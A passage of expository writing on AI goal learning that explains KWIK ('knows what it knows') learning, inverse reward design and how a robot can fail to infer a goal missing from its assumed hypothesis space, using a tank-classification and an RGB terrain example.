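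One method they discuss is *KWIK learning*, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the examples. It classifies a new picture only if all the hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks for a label. In the tank example, the learner can classify a dark picture of an American tank without asking, because both rules give the same answer. The rules disagree on a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner asks, and the label "American" eliminates the brightness rule.

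This is very close to the sequence for instructions, with hypotheses in place of readings. KWIK learning can also guarantee a limit on the number of questions and, under certain conditions, no critical errors. Taylor and colleagues prefer this to conformal prediction, the statistical method behind the kitchen robot's questions, because a 95% success rate isn't enough when a single error could be disastrous.

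The efficient KWIK methods known in 2016 worked only for simple sets of hypotheses, and their guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is right. Inverse reward design has a similar requirement. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on it, allows the space of possible true goals to differ from the space of rewards the designer can write, but it still assumes a prior over those goals and a practical way to update that prior.

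### Where the candidates come from

A parser's grammar fixes the candidate structures in advance, but no comparable grammar exists for goals. The system's designer has to assume a set of possible goals, and if the intended goal isn't in that set, the system can't infer it from any amount of evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the case where their robot describes terrain by its red, green and blue values. On their maps, targets are yellow, lava is red and grass is green. In pure colours, yellow is red plus green, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the three values, a target must be worth the same as a lava cell plus a grass cell. No choice of weights can penalise both lava and grass and still reward the target. The robot could weigh every goal in its space in exact proportion to the evidence without ever considering Alice's goal.

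The robot may not detect the gap. Its probabilities over an assumed space of goals always add up to 1, even if every goal in the space is wrong, and more evidence may concentrate them on one of those goals. A KWIK learner can also stop asking because all its remaining hypotheses share the same mistake. A parser has this problem when its grammar lacks a rule, as with the four missing structures of the block command. But if the grammar allows no structure for a sentence, the parser returns nothing, which is easy to notice.

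A learner could watch for something similar by checking whether any of its hypotheses predicts the data well, and ask for help if none does. Taylor and colleagues describe a version of KWIK learning that handles some cases where no hypothesis is right. Even when the hypotheses are simple weighted sums, the number of labels this version needs from people can grow exponentially with the number of features.
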